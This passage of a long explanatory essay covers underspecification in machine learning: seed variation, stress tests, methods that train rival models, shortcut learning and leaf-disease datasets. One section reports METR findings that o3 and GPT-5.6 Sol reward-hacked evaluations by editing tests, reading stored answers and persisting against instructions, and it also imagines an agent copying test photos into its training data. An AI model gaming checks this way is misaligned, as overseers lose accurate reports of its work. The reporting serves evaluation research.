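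The medical evidence in the same paper is weaker. Ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007). The researchers also compared how much ten versions of a skin-condition classifier varied within each of four skin types. The versions varied more than chance would easily explain on only one type (p = 0.03). With four comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that extreme about 11% of the time, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

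All these networks are small by present standards, and the BiT results are only weak evidence about much larger ones. More recent work examines how the seed affects comparisons between models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) starts from an estimate that 86% of papers on classifying medical images had a more than 5% chance of wrongly claiming to outperform a rival method. That estimate left out the effect of the seed. Including it in simulations raised the amount of evidence researchers need to claim an improvement, although the paper calls its results preliminary. If the contractor trains two kinds of network once each and keeps the better one, he may only be choosing the luckier seed.

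### Three kinds of stress test

A stress test begins with a falsifiable claim about the model's behaviour, which D'Amour and colleagues call a contract. The held-out test checks one contract, that the model's accuracy will stay about the same on new examples from the same source. Other requirements need their own tests, and the paper describes three ways to build them.

A stratified evaluation divides the existing test examples into groups and compares the scores. If the grower needs the app to work on seedlings as well as on fruiting plants, the contractor can calculate its accuracy separately for each. This takes little extra work because he already has the photos. The usual difficulty is that some groups are small. When the researchers compared skin types this way, one type appeared in only 109 of their images, too few for a reliable conclusion. A stratified evaluation cannot expose the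 cloth rule, since the student's photos include no diseased leaves on grey cloth.

A shifted evaluation uses test examples from a new source that differs in a known way. If the app must work on the pickers' own phones under greenhouse light, the contractor has to take photos with those phones in that light and have someone label them. D'Amour and colleagues used this kind of test on models that predict eye pressure from a person's genes. Many genetic variants occur together, so a model can use any one of a cluster and score about the same. They built 1,000 models that used different variants and tested them on British participants, like those in the training data, and on non-British ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same ranking both times. The standard method for choosing variants did no better than the rest on the new population.

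A contrastive evaluation changes one thing about an example and compares the model's answers before and after. The contractor could cut each leaf out of its photo and paste it onto the other cloth. If the answer changes, the model has violated the requirement that the background must not matter. He does not need to know whether the leaf is diseased, because the two answers should match either way.

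The paper's most elaborate contrastive test concerns acute kidney injury, a common complication in hospital patients. The model predicts it up to 48 hours ahead from patients' records. The blood tests in those records measure the patient's condition, but their timing also reflects hospital routine. Most patients have blood taken in the morning, and staff take extra samples from patients who already worry them. A model that learned these habits might fail at a hospital with different routines. The researchers trained 15 versions, using five seeds for each of three network designs, on data from more than 700,000 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They then shifted the recorded times in the test data and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis.

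Scores fell, and the versions differed more from one another. Two versions that differed only in their seed each changed many of their decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. The researchers acknowledge that the test is imperfect, because kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests contained some medical information. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without time stamps scored just as well on the ordinary test, so the model did not need the time of day.

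A model's result on one stress test is a poor guide to its result on another. When the 100 BERT versions were adapted, this time to judge whether one sentence follows from another, their results on different stress tests were mostly weakly related. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend designing tests around the requirements of each application rather than using a standard set. Someone has to think of those requirements first, and the contractor will test the model with leaves pasted onto other backgrounds only if he already suspects that the cloth affects its predictions.

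### Training rival models on purpose

A person looking through the student's photos might notice the cloth and ask whether it was supposed to matter. Alignment researchers call a case like this, where the examples fit more than one plausible idea of what somebody meant, an inductive ambiguity. The research problem is to make software detect such cases and refer them to a person.

To reveal the ambiguity, the software needs a second rule to compare with the first. Requesting labels for the examples a model is least certain about, a common way to save on labelling, does not solve the problem. A model that had learned the cloth rule would be least certain about cloth of a medium shade. The contractor would receive photos of leaves on dark grey cloth and label each by its spots, without knowing why the software had picked it. The model might well respond by adjusting its threshold for how dark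 the cloth has to be.

Training again with another seed may not produce a model that relies on different features. Teney and colleagues tested this with images made of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In the training images, all four tiles agreed with the label, so a model could have used any of them. In each test, only one tile agreed with the label and the rest were random. Ordinary training produced models that were almost perfect when that tile was the handwritten digit, which was the easiest to learn, and no better than guessing otherwise. Their accuracy averaged 62.5% across the four tests.

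To get different rules, Teney and colleagues train several models together and penalize any two that respond to the same changes in an image. They calculate each model's input gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels would most affect its answer. The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between two models' gradients, so it is 1 when both models respond to the same changes and 0 when the gradients are at right angles. A lesion model responds to the pixels of the leaf and a cloth model to those around it, so this pair would get almost no penalty.

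Models could satisfy this penalty alone trivially, by each relying on a few isolated pixels. Even with 1,024 models, the best ones averaged only 71.9%. Adding a second penalty pushed the models to respond to the kinds of variation that occur in real images. With both penalties, some fine-tuning and a final step that combined the best models, eight models were enough to reach 85.4%, compared with 85.5% from training directly on the test conditions.

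They also tried the method on microscope images of tissue, where a model has to recognise tumours in samples from hospitals outside its training data. They kept most of an existing network fixed and retrained only the last step. Ordinary training reached 68.4% accuracy on the new hospitals, and the result changed by only about 0.1 points from seed to seed. A contractor who compared seeds would have concluded that the models were interchangeable. When the researchers required the models to differ, some did worse than this and others did better, with the best reaching 82.5%. An existing method called NoisyStudent reached 86.7%.

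Both results depend on picking the best model, which the researchers did using labels from the test conditions. A real project might not have those labels, but a few may be enough. Accuracy on 1% of the images from the new hospitals (fewer than 1,000 images) predicted accuracy on the rest almost perfectly.

Lee and colleagues made the choice between models part of their method, DivDis. They train one network with several "heads", final stages that each give their own answer. Every head must fit the labelled photos, but they also train the heads to answer unlabelled photos from where the system will be used as independently of one another as possible.

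Independence is a better target than disagreement. Suppose the contractor adds 100 unlabelled photos, 25 for each combination of leaf and cloth. A lesion head and a cloth head agree on 50 of them, and knowing one head's prediction doesn't help predict the other's. Their mutual information, which the method minimises, is zero. Two cloth heads always agree, and their mutual information is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If one cloth head made the opposite prediction to the other on each of these photos, they would always disagree, but their mutual information would still be 0.69 because both would be using only the cloth.

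The software then ranks the unlabelled photos by how strongly the heads disagree, and a person labels the top few. The software keeps the head that gets the most of these right. On benchmarks where a misleading feature matched the label perfectly in training, as the cloth does, DivDis with four such labels beat two methods that adjusted an ordinary model using 128 labels. In some experiments a single label was enough.

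The heads can differ on the unlabelled photos, so choosing those photos is part of writing the specification. If the contractor took them on the student's table, every head could give the same answers and he would learn nothing. If he collected them only on sunny days, he would not discover rules that differ only at dusk.

Newer research suggests that ordinary repetition still misses a great deal. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) describes a method for finding accurate models that rely on features as different as possible. On METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset, the method produced three models whose most important genes did not overlap with those of ten ordinary runs. A scientist who used only the ten runs to judge which genes matter would have missed the genes these three models relied on most. The paper also suggests estimating how underspecified a pipeline is by repeatedly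 searching for further models and tracking how quickly their scores decline, though nobody has yet established that this works.

Some researchers combine the rival models instead of choosing between them. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) builds an ensemble, a group of models that answer jointly, from several that perform well. If a lesion model and a cloth model vote on a diseased leaf on grey cloth, they split evenly. The split is a useful warning that something is unclear, but the grower still does not know whether her plant is sick. If nine of ten models learned the cloth, they will outvote the one that learned the lesions. D'Amour and colleagues make the more general point that averaging over all the members of F* may be worse than choosing one carefully, since some are known to fail in new conditions.

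### Showing the client the disputed images

The company Aligned AI has built demonstrations in which a person makes the choice. They are part of its concept extrapolation programme. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) defines the term as safely extending a concept, feature or goal from a narrow context to a more general one.

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated an old and probably untrue story about a military image classifier. In the story, all the photos with tanks show sunny days and all the photos without tanks show cloudy ones, so the classifier learns to recognise the weather. They trained a classifier on a set of photos with this flaw, and it failed on new photos without it. Their software then used the new, unlabelled photos to find a second rule that also fitted the original labels. It displayed the two photos on which the rules disagreed most, a tank that the first rule classified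 as forest and a forest that it classified as a tank. Anyone who knows what the classifier is for can tell from these two photos which rule is the intended one. Their company published no accuracy figures with the demonstration, and when a reader asked how the software worked, it promised the details in a later paper.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes a second demonstration, using a video game in which a character has to reach a coin. In all the training levels the coin was at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then placed the coin at random. A player trained in the ordinary way got it in 59.1% of levels, hardly more than the 55.5% for a simple program that always moved right and came across many coins on the way.

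Aligned AI's system explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and produced two candidate goals. It could show a person one typical image for each goal so that they could select the intended one. After further training on the selected goal, the player got the coin in 71.7% of levels. Another version pursued the average of both goals without asking anyone and got the coin in 65.4%. The person's answer therefore added about six percentage points, and noticing the ambiguity without asking added about as much.

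These are the company's own results on one game, and they are hard for others to check because the algorithm is proprietary. Anyone who already knows about the ambiguity also has a simpler remedy, which is to vary the training data. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with even slightly varied coin positions was enough to produce the intended goal. The student could likewise have photographed a few diseased leaves on grey cloth. So software that finds rival rules is most useful when nobody has noticed the coincidence in the data.

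The software cannot find every rule that fits the training photos. With five yes-or-no features that always coincide in those photos, 30 of the 32 combinations are missing, and more than a billion rules fit. Real photos have far more than five features. Teney and colleagues object that methods which train only two models would miss most of the rules even in their four-tile images. Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads on a toy problem, but used two in most of their experiments. Since nobody can review a billion rules, the software has to favour some, and the client never hears about the rest. If the two heads differ in how they respond to the camera, the grower will answer a question about cameras and may never be asked about the cloth.

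The client may also be unable to answer. The grower can say at once that a spotted leaf on grey cloth is sick. But if the rival rules differ over leaves with one faint yellow patch, she may need a laboratory test to find out which of those plants are infected.

### Whether experts can recognise the better model

In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) tested whether specialists can tell rival models apart. They used the records of 85,432 American men treated for prostate cancer to predict who would be alive ten years later. An ordinary model scored well, but at some points its predicted chance of survival rose as the cancer became more advanced, with everything else equal.

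The researchers surveyed five clinicians, discussed the answers with a specialist, and identified nine features, such as age and tumour stage, for which a higher value should never improve the predicted outcome. They then trained a second model constrained to follow these nine rules. Both models scored 0.77 on the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across a wide range of training-set sizes, the rules never reduced performance, and with very little data they improved it. When the researchers reversed the rules as a check, performance fell. F* therefore included a model consistent with the clinicians' knowledge, but not one for every arbitrary set of rules. This supports the prediction by D'Amour and colleagues that a sound extra requirement need not reduce accuracy.

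Clinicians did less well at choosing between finished models. The researchers used pairs of models trained on only 400 patients, which had similar scores but clearly different behaviour. After watching a training video and working through practice questions, six clinicians reviewed 36 patients each, 216 in total. For every patient they saw two charts of the five features that most influenced the prediction, one from a model with the clinical rules and one from a model without them. They preferred the model that followed the rules 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance.

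Vallon and colleagues emphasise a more hopeful result, that clinicians chose the model that followed the rules more often when the two charts for a patient differed more. The odds of that choice rose by about a third for each unit of their measure of difference (p = 0.031). They take this as first evidence that clinicians' feedback could one day be used to train such models. The trend deserves a larger study, but with six clinicians and no overall success, it is weak evidence that experts can choose well.

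The charts may be partly to blame. The rules describe how a prediction should change when the cancer is more advanced, but each chart showed a patient at a single stage, so a model could break a rule without any one chart looking wrong. Showing the same patient at two stages would have revealed the violation, much as pasting a leaf onto another cloth reveals that a model relies on the cloth. Charts of influential features are also unstable. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, trained 1,000 networks on financial data, changing only the random seed, and found that equally accurate networks could give conflicting explanations for the same person. Averaging several networks made the explanations more consistent, but if all the networks had learned to rely on the cloth, the explanations would consistently identify it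 as influential.

Showing the grower disputed photos works well because she recognises sick leaves more easily than she describes them. The clinicians, by contrast, could state the rules but could not pick out the model that followed them.

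## Solutions nobody specified

A contractor who finds out which rule his model follows still has to decide whether the rule is a fault. He can't decide this by checking whether anyone asked for the rule, because nobody specifies most of what a search returns.

The model may take a shortcut by relying on the black cloth, which predicts disease only in the student's photos. If the contractor tells an AI agent to raise the held-out score, the agent may copy the 800 test photos into the training set, which exploits the scoring rule without improving the model. The model may also learn to detect a slight curl in the leaves that appears days before any spots, a discovery the grower would welcome. Or it may learn to predict disease from a blue glove at the edge of the photo, because the picker who wears blue gloves carries blight on his knife. The glove pattern is real, but the grower would refuse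 it because she has promised her staff that the app won't monitor them.

Each result needs a different response. The contractor needs new photos to deal with the cloth and a better-protected test to deal with the copying. He can leave the leaf curl alone. The glove pattern is real, so more data won't remove it, and the grower has to decide what her promise covers.

### Shortcuts and the tank story

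A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a pattern that predicts the label in the collected data but not where the model will be used. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as the real world. They suggest that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning, and that animals and students may take shortcuts too.

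The most popular example is the army's tank detector that learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks, and it probably never happened. Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects decades of retellings, which disagree about nearly everything. Depending on the version, the tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the detector relied on clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. No retelling leads back to an original report. The earliest printed version, from 1992, already calls the story a "legend". Jeff Kaufman made his own search in *Detecting Tanks* and had to rule out a promising dataset because of that 1992 version.

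The story probably grew out of a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled in 2013 that, about half a century earlier, he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks and had suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone had confirmed this. Gwern connects the talk with an early 1960s project that looked for tanks in aerial photographs. Its researchers were already removing differences in overall brightness from their images, so the flaw is unlikely, and one of them later remembered the method as working well. The army classified the final reports, which may help explain why nobody corrected the rumour.

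Gwern also argues that the story exaggerates how often such failures ruin a system. He cites a 2011 experiment in which a car classifier scored 57% on its own image collection and 36% on another. The drop was large, but the classifier was still far from useless. However, the experiment used an older type of model, and a client who had paid for a score of 57% would still have reason to complain about 36%.

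A better example of a real shortcut comes from the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, whom Gwern quotes. His team wanted to recognise 54 classes of insects. The specimens sat in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by class, and the student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in different patterns on different days, so each class had its own bubble pattern. The classifier did surprisingly well until a saliency map, which shows the pixels that most influence an answer, revealed that it was using the bubbles rather than the insects.

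Dietterich advises randomising the order even if you don't know what you are controlling for. Unlike a stress test, this doesn't require you to suspect a particular problem first. If the tomato student had shuffled his leaves, there would have been healthy and diseased ones on both cloths.

### Exploits of the scoring rule

An exploit raises the score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. Dietterich's classifier did that work, since it named the insects in its test photos.

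*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, describes exploits by models from several developers. METR gave the models programming and AI research tasks. Some models changed the tests or the scoring code, or found the answer that the scoring system used to check their work. Most of the examples come from OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, and the program it wrote looked up the answer that the scoring system had already calculated.

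METR found exploits in 0.7% of o3's runs on one collection of tasks. Exploits were more than 43 times as common on a second collection, which included a task where o3 eventually used an exploit in every run. The model could see the whole scoring function in the second collection, which may have made it easier to bypass. But those tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the difference.

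The true rates could be higher. METR checked for exploits by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having another model read the records of each run. On runs of an older model, both methods found the same two exploits, the record review alone found two more, and the score check alone found one more.

Telling o3 not to do this made little difference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that o3 exploited the task in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 95% with a prompt that asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. METR ran each prompt 20 times, so the counts were 16 and 19, and chance could easily explain the difference. Still, the exploits continued even when the prompt stated the requirement to follow the designer's intention. METR's human testers, who could earn more money by scoring higher, almost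 never did anything comparable, although a few cheated in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late.

A contractor can tell an exploit from a shortcut by checking the same test problems without the scoring program. Dietterich's classifier would still identify the insects in its test photos correctly, because the bubbles are in the photos. The program from o3 would no longer be impossibly fast, because it would have no stored answer to find. For this reason, METR suggests fixing the scoring function when an exploit is found, and warns that punishing the model instead may teach it exploits that are harder to detect.

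### Discoveries that hold up

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted age to within about three and a half years and sex with an AUC of 0.97, which means that for a randomly chosen man and woman, the network gives the man the higher "male" score 97% of the time. The researchers say people had not previously thought these factors were present or measurable in such images.

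The researchers had asked for a prediction of sex but had not specified which visual cue to use. To find the cue, they trained smaller networks that highlight the image regions used in each prediction. Ophthalmologists then reviewed 100 images without knowing which prediction they were looking at. For sex, the networks mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. This narrows down where the signal is but does not show what it looks like, and the larger networks that produced the main reported scores may have used something else as well.

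The result for sex was the same in British and American groups of patients. Both groups came from the same two programmes as the training images, so this was closer to a held-out test than to a test in new conditions. But a coincidence like the student's cloth would have had to separate men from women in both programmes, and it is hard to think of one that would. Poplin and colleagues welcomed the finding because they wanted to estimate the risk of heart disease from a quick photograph, and the medical records doctors normally use are often incomplete. The 2026 breast cancer models that relied on unfamiliar genes might also lead to a welcome discovery, but someone would first have to show that those genes matter in patients.

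Clients also turn down solutions that work, like the finance customers who preferred models they could understand to more accurate ones. Gwern's list of unexpected solutions includes a much older example from mathematics and economics, the search for the cheapest diet that supplies enough nutrients. The problem does not require the food to be palatable, so a correct answer can be a menu that nobody would eat.

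The retinal finding could be unwelcome in other settings. The same networks predicted whether a person smoked, though much less reliably (AUC 0.71). Suppose a clinic photographs patients' eyes to check for diabetic damage, and a health insurer offers to buy the predictions about smoking. The pattern would be as real as it was for the researchers, but many patients would object, and so would a clinic that had promised to use the photos only for that check.

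### Three questions for sorting them

A builder who has found an unrequested pattern can ask whether it holds in use, whether the client would accept it once somebody explained it, and whether it harms anything that nobody mentioned. The cases so far come out like this:

| Result | Holds in use? | Would the client accept it? | Unmentioned harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects recognised by bubbles | No | No | Depends on who relies on it |
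| Program that looks up the stored answer | No | No | Depends on who relies on it |
| Sex from retinal photos, to estimate heart risk | Probably | Yes | None apparent |
| Smoking from retinal photos, sold to an insurer | Partly | Perhaps | Yes, to patients |
| Sick plants recognised by a blue glove | Yes | No | Yes, to the picker |

Whether a solution is valid depends on the conditions in which it will be used, and the client may not have specified them. In a 1996 experiment that Gwern describes, an engineer had a computer evolve a circuit on a chip to tell a low tone from a high one without using any timing parts. The finished circuit needed some components that were not connected to the rest, and it worked perfectly only within the ten-degree range of room temperatures it was exposed to during the two weeks of evolution. This is an ingenious solution for a heated laboratory but a shortcut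 for a greenhouse roof, so a client who never mentioned temperature would have to choose a range before anyone could call the circuit valid.

Whether the client accepts the pattern depends on how the contractor explains it. The grower may well agree if he tells her that his model "uses information near the edge of the photo", but she would object if he said that the app will flag healthy plants because a particular man has touched them. An explanation therefore has to include a case where the pattern goes against her interests. It also has to be correct, which is difficult when the only evidence is a map of highlighted pixels.

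Asking about harm separately is necessary because a client can be happy with a pattern that hurts someone else, as with the university that gains from splitting up a needy student's scholarship.

### Ink on the skin

The surgical ink that misled a skin-cancer classifier looks like a standard shortcut. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a melanoma classifier on three sets of images, each showing 130 lesions, to compare marked and unmarked skin. The ink made the classifier more likely to call a lesion malignant. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a later study, notes that ink next to harmless moles significantly reduced specificity, the share of harmless lesions that a classifier correctly clears.

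Gwern objects that this does not prove the classifier is worse in practice. The ink is evidence of a doctor's concern, so a system that uses it may predict cancer better on real patients. The same goes for another classifier, which had learned to associate cancer with the rulers that dermatologists hold against suspicious lesions. That pattern holds in use as long as dermatologists keep measuring the lesions that worry them.

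A hypothetical clinic shows why the three questions have different answers here. Of 1,000 lesions, 50 are melanomas. The doctor marks 40 of these in ink, along with 100 of the 950 harmless lesions. A classifier that looks only for ink finds 40 melanomas and clears 850 harmless lesions, so its accuracy is 89%, and this will hold as long as she marks lesions the same way. But she bought it for a second opinion, and it only repeats her own judgment. It also classifies the ten melanomas she missed as harmless, which may stop her from looking at them again.

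The pattern therefore passes on use but fails on acceptance and harm. A hospital manager deciding which patients to see first might accept it, since a doctor's concern is a good reason to move a patient up the list. Gwern proposes a trial in several hospitals that would follow every case until doctors knew whether it was cancer. The trial would show whether the classifier predicts well across hospitals with different marking habits, but it couldn't settle whether the classifier's answer should be independent of the doctor's, because that is a requirement on which the doctor and the manager differ.

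### Whether a system can fail a requirement nobody stated

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI, wrote the 1992 version of the tank story. In a passage that Gwern quotes, they ask whether anyone can say that a network has failed when it gives an unexpected answer. They suggest that one could equally say it was using "a different definition" all along and that the new pictures revealed the difference.

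A serious defence of the system is that it did not fail, because it met the only standard anyone gave it, which was a set of examples. On this view, the fault lies with whoever chose the examples. The defence is also useful because it directs attention to the people who can fix the problem.

The reply is that some requirements are binding even if nobody states them. The Dreyfuses themselves point out that puzzles asking for the next number in a sequence always have more than one possible answer, but most people share a sense of which answer is reasonable. The picker who moves the seedlings relies on the same kind of shared sense. On this view, a contractor whose app detects black cloth has not delivered an app that "finds sick plants", even if the grower never mentioned backgrounds.

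Both sides can be right, because they use "fail" differently. The cloth model meets its specification but not the grower's requirement, so she loses her tomatoes even if the defence clears the software of blame.

Without a limit, this reply would let a client reject any finished system over a new wish. A reasonable limit is that an unstated requirement binds the builder only if both parties would have agreed to it immediately if someone had raised it before the work began. Offline use and ignoring the cloth both pass this test. The number of false alerts the grower will tolerate does not, because she could not have given a number at that point. She may still need the app changed, but she cannot fairly say that the contractor broke an agreement. Independence from the doctor's ink is borderline, because the answer would have depended on whether the builder asked the doctor or the manager.

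The defence also assumes that the system had no way of knowing what people wanted. That is true of a leaf classifier and, METR notes, of older game-playing systems, such as one that controlled a boat in a race without knowing what a race is. The assumption is much less convincing for language models. After o3 planned to look up the stored answer, METR asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, though, it reliably answered that its exploits were what the user wanted. METR also allows that models might treat its tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

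The Dreyfuses thought that a network would need something like a human brain and upbringing to share people's sense of which generalisations are sensible. The answers from o3 suggest that a model can learn enough of that sense to describe the intended task but still do something else.

### Scoring GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators have to decide what counts as a failure before they can report a number. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

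METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task "within the expected evaluation constraints". Expected constraints can include requirements that nobody wrote down. In many runs of one task in the earlier tests of o3, the model wrongly assumed that the answers were available somewhere and wrote code to read them. It is debatable whether this was cheating, since there were no answers to read, but METR counted it.

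For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended mostly on what METR did with the cheating runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. Counting a cheating run as a failure is correct if the client wants to know how often the model does the job as intended, but it may underrate the model's ability, because a model that used an exploit might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with a solution it never produced. Leaving these runs out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most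 to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator who worded them differently might get different figures.

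## Agricultural image recognition

Instead of paying a student to photograph leaves, the tomato contractor could have downloaded PlantVillage, a free collection of 54,305 photos of single leaves from 14 crops, in 38 classes such as "tomato, late blight" and "tomato, healthy". Researchers who train networks on it usually report scores above 98% on a held-out test. However, as with the student's black cloth, the backgrounds of the photos are correlated with the labels, so a network can score well partly by recognizing the background.

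### Eight pixels of background

PlantVillage's photographers picked each leaf, laid it on a grey or black background and photographed it outdoors with a single digital camera, on sunny or cloudy days. In 2016, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé trained a network on these photos, and it reached about 99% accuracy. Noyan (2022) recounts in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* that the network's accuracy fell to 31% on photos from other online collections. Mohanty and colleagues expected a larger and more varied set of photos to solve the problem. Noyan suspected that something in the photos other than the disease revealed the correct labels, in which case simply collecting more photos would not help.

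To test this, Noyan reduced each photo to eight background pixels, four from the corners and four from the midpoints of the sides. These pixels are less than 0.1% of the background and contain no information about disease. Noyan trained a random forest, a simple standard classifier, on the pixels from 80% of the photos and tested it on the rest. It picked the correct class out of 38 for 49.0% of the test photos, compared with 2.6% for random guessing. The same procedure scored 11.7% on handwritten digits with uniform backgrounds, where guessing would score 10%, so the procedure does not produce high scores by itself.

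Noyan blames the conditions in which people took the photos. If a photographer works through one disease at a time, as Dietterich's students did with their boxes of insects, all the leaves with that disease are photographed in the same afternoon light. A classifier can then rely on the lighting instead of signs of the disease.

Mohanty and colleagues had already tried removing the backgrounds, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The small drop suggests that their network relied on the leaves, but a network could still use the lighting and blur on a leaf to recognise photos taken on the same afternoon. If a photo is yellowish and slightly blurred, the leaf stays that way after the background is removed.

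Noyan checked this by reducing each photo to a single number measuring its blur. A classifier given only this number was right for 11.7% of whole photos, 10.8% of backgrounds and 10.0% of cut-out leaves, so removing the background removed little of the information in the blur.

These blur scores are less impressive than they look next to the 2.6% baseline, because the classes differ in size. *AgriPath* (Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia, 2026) lists 5,507 orange leaves in the collection, all with the same disease. A program that named that disease for every photo would be right about 10% of the time. The blur test is therefore weak evidence, although the argument about light does not depend on it. The eight-pixel score is far above both baselines.

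Adding field photos can introduce a new bias. Noyan describes an extended version of PlantVillage with 58 classes, of which 28 had only laboratory photos and 18 had only field photos. A network trained on it could rule out 28 of the 58 classes just by recognising that a photo came from a field.

### Whether trained networks use the background

Noyan's test shows that a shortcut was available, but not whether any particular network used it. The random forest was given only the background, while a network trained on whole photos could use the lesions, the background or both. To find out which it uses, researchers have to change what the test photos contain.

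*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) reports tests on eight agricultural image collections. The networks trained on whole photos but were tested on only a 20 by 20 pixel square from a corner or the centre, enlarged to the usual size. On a 15-class version of PlantVillage, they scored between 9.1% and 19.1%, against 6.7% for random guessing. On WeedCrop, whose two classes are crop and weed, they scored between 85.6% and 92.4%, against 50% for guessing.

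Both sets of scores are hard to interpret. A network can score well on the squares by always predicting the largest class, and Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that unequal class sizes explain some, but not all, of their results. The central squares can also contain some of the plant. But an enlarged square looks unlike any training photo, so a network that relies on the background in ordinary photos may still misclassify the square. The low PlantVillage scores therefore don't prove that those networks didn't use the background.

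The same paper examines which individual units inside the networks respond to visual properties such as edges and textures. In this analysis, which excluded PlantVillage, 27.4% of 48,013 unit-property pairings held up on new images. That share was highest for a sugarcane collection with moderate dependence on background and lowest for a cassava collection with high dependence, so a client can't use it to judge how much a network relies on the background.

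Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*, separated the leaf from the background in 20,638 PlantVillage photos of tomatoes, potatoes and peppers, covering 15 classes. Their network scored 98.97% on the original photos, 96.62% on leaves against plain black, and 23.58% on backgrounds with the leaf removed.

Molhi and colleagues first trained a network on PlantVillage in the usual way, and it scored 99.13%. They then trained it further on equal parts of original photos, leaves on black, and leaves on random backgrounds, so that it would learn to ignore what was behind the leaf. This lowered its ordinary score by only 0.16 points. But they report the background-only score just for the final network, so we can't tell how much the ordinary network depended on the background or how much the extra training reduced that dependence.

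Even 23.58% may overstate what the background contributed. Always naming the largest class would score 15.5%, its share of the photos. Molhi and colleagues also note that the outline of the missing leaf could remain visible.

They summarise the result in a "Background Bias Coefficient":

(98.97 − 23.58) / 98.97 ≈ 0.76

They take this to mean that about 76% of the network's predictive ability comes from the leaf, which does not follow. Two networks could have the same coefficient and both score 23.58% on backgrounds alone, even if the background has no effect on the first network's prediction when a leaf is present but overrides a faint lesion in the second. Only the second would fail in a greenhouse. To distinguish them, the contractor needs photos in which the leaf and the background conflict, such as a diseased leaf on the student's grey cloth.

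There is good evidence that networks could exploit the backgrounds in PlantVillage's photos, but much weaker evidence of how much ordinary networks do. Either way, the results on photos from outside the dataset are poor.

### Scores outside the laboratory

Two benchmarks published in 2026 compare laboratory photos with photos taken among growing plants. Mooraj and colleagues assembled about 111,000 photos of 16 crops and ran their experiments on a more balanced set of 28,482. *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues, 2026) merges six public collections from three continents into 167,427 photos of 18 crops. The six include PlantVillage and PlantDoc, which has 2,569 field photos.

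Both teams report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. A perfect score is 100. In the first three rows of the table, the laboratory photos come from PlantVillage and the field photos from PlantDoc. The AgriPath rows are for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a conventional image network.

| Benchmark | Training photos | Score on laboratory photos | Score on field photos |
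|---|---|---|---|
| Nalwanga and colleagues | PlantVillage | 99.1 | 12.9 |
| Nalwanga and colleagues | PlantDoc | 34.1 | 58.1 |
| Nalwanga and colleagues | All six collections | 98.9 | 39.6 |
| AgriPath | Laboratory only | 97.5 | 6.3 |
| AgriPath | Field only | 12.8 | 78.8 |
| AgriPath | Both | 97.1 | 74.6 |

The PlantVillage model, trained only on laboratory photos, was nearly useless in the field. It often failed to recognise even the crop in PlantDoc's photos, scoring 24.1 on that easier task. Nalwanga and colleagues call this a cross-region failure because PlantVillage comes from the United States and PlantDoc from India. But the collections also differ in their backgrounds, cameras and lighting, so the experiment can't separate the effects of changing country from those of leaving the laboratory.

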